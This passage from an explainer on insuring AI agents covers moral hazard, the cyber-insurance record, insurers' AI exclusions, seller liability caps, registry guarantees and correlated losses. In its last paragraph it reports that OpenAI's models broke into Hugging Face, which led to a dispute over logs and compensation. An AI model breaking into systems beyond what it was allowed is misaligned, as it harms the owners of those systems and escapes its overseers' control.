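| Full insurance at a fixed price | $0 | No |
| Full insurance, with a lower price for safer agents | $50,000 | Yes |

Insurance at a fixed price makes a wealthy company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. But insurance priced according to risk can make a small company more careful than it would be uninsured, because its premiums reflect harm that it could otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt.

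*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) analyzes when the good effect outweighs the bad one. Insurers can inspect policyholders, require precautions, make policyholders bear part of each loss, or refuse to pay if they break the terms. Insurers can also fund safety research and share what they learn. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that mainly hurt people other than a company's customers, because a company has less reason to prevent those on its own. Trout works at AIUC, but the company did not fund the study.

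Nuclear power is Trout's most impressive example. American insurers formed a pool that inspects each reactor and charges more for riskier ones. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate was closer. So insurers can sometimes judge a rare danger well with little claims history, at least when they can inspect every site.

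An insurer that is too lenient eventually has to pay the resulting claims, whereas a lenient auditor may never bear any of the loss. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* therefore proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to letting AI developers choose and pay licensed private auditors, an arrangement that resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. But insurers can also compete for customers by charging too little or asking too few questions, especially in a fast-growing market where large claims may not arrive for years.

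### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is the closest precedent. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would spread good security by offering discounts for it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that this didn't happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but not that it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Most then based their prices on the company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could still pay the same premium.

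Insurers were better at predicting their total losses. Trout reports that in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid claims worth only 32.4% of the premiums they earned. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices. Trout attributes the surge to the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff see an unexpected wave of ransomware as evidence of how little insurers understood. Even an insurer that correctly predicts that 50 of its 1,000 customers will have a breach may not know which 50. Customers have little reason to improve their security unless the insurer can tell which of them are riskier.

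Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for an insurers' think tank, are more positive. They cite a survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cyber insurance. But they acknowledge that insurers still struggle to tell safer customers from riskier ones. In another survey, almost a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included free help with managing risk. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard, so a simple requirement may have worked where detailed pricing did not.

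Companies can spend more on security without having fewer breaches. ChannelE2E reports data from the research firm Forrester in which insured organizations had fewer breaches, but insurers reject companies with poor security, so the insured ones may have been safer to begin with.

A study by the insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen deals with this problem better. It used more than ten years of data on Marsh's clients with revenue under $1 billion, and compared companies that bought cyber insurance with similar ones that did not. Marsh's *MythBusters* reports no evidence that buying insurance made a ransomware attack more likely, which is reassuring about moral hazard. But it also doesn't report that attacks became less common, as one would expect if insurers had made their customers much safer. The study did not measure how much damage the attacks did. Marsh also earns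 money when companies buy insurance.

Insurance may do more to limit damage than to prevent attacks. Hui, Hui and Yue (2019), in *Cyber Insurance and Risk Management*, built a model in which insured companies put less effort into preventing breaches and more into containing them. An insurer for AI agents could pay for experts to stop a faulty agent and restore any files it deleted, even if the insurer had failed to spot the fault beforehand.

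### Insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers would rather exclude AI from coverage than inspect it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes this shift in the American market in 2026. A standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available on 1 January. More than 60 insurers asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions that year, and by late April regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. One exclusion, proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, the organization that writes standard policy language confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

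Approval lets insurers exclude AI, but not all of them will. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to. Many older policies don't mention AI and may still cover it. In a July report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that this unpriced coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. A company with such a policy pays the same premium whether its agent is safe or dangerous.

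An insurance exclusion can make a wealthy company more careful, because it has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself. It has much less effect on a startup with $200,000 in the bank, and the startup's victims may recover very little. Some companies will respond by not using agents at all, which prevents accidents but also gives up the benefits.

Specialist insurers offer an alternative. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy for a particular AI system and pays if the system falls short. Policies like this give the insurer something definite to measure, but accuracy on a defined task reflects only some of what an agent with access to a company's mailbox might do.

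### What sellers and registries agree to pay

AI sellers also limit their own losses by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other AI developers have similar terms, according to CSIS. The main exception is that several developers protect customers against intellectual property claims.

Suppose the seller of a control plane used the same cap, and a software failure cost a customer $10 million. If that customer paid $540,000 a year, like the firm with 3,000 licensed staff in the earlier example, the seller would owe at most $540,000, or 5.4% of the loss. In the worked example about screening skills, the operator chose the thorough review only once its share of the loss reached about 57%. The seller would also lose revenue from customers who left after the failure, but many would have to leave to close that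 gap.

A liability cap based on fees would be zero for a free catalog. Operators of software catalogs commonly offer them "as is" and disclaim responsibility for what others publish there. Such disclaimers are understandable from volunteers who earn nothing from a listing, but harder to justify from a company that charges for a "verified" badge. They also generally bind only people who accepted the terms. Someone else defrauded by a listed agent could still try to sue the registry, but would first have to find out which registry had listed the agent.

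A registry's operator could show confidence in its checks by accepting some liability. For example, it could promise to refund customers up to $10,000 if a skill with its badge steals their passwords. Buyers could then compare registries by what each would pay, which is much easier than comparing their scanners. The operator would need to limit the total or buy insurance, since one popular malicious skill could bring thousands of claims at once.

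### Losses that are too large or too scattered to insure

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $10 million, and will hardly ever have more than 25. But if all the companies use the same AI model, and claims arise only when it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average loss is still $10 million, but the insurer needs 100 times that amount available to be sure of paying.

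CSIS considers this one of the main reasons insurers offer so little coverage to AI developers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Insurers also have little claims history. Losses from AI-generated falsehoods and similar problems have ranged from about 800 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement.

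Very large losses also weaken the incentive to be careful. If a company has $100 million in assets and a $50 million policy, it and its insurer can together lose at most $150 million, even if its agent does $10 billion of harm. Noema makes this point about AI disasters and proposes that courts be able to impose punitive damages for smaller accidents before a disaster happens. Trout would instead require leading AI developers to insure against a few kinds of catastrophe, ideally through a specialized insurer they jointly own. That insurer could inspect all of them, but the amount it could pay would still be limited.

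At the other extreme, some harms lead to no claims. If an agent wasted ten minutes of a million people's time, the total loss would be about 167,000 hours, but hardly anyone would sue over ten minutes. The agent's insurer would receive no claims and have no reason to raise the premium. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company at least knew who was responsible and could hire lawyers. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing to help defend against such attacks. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.
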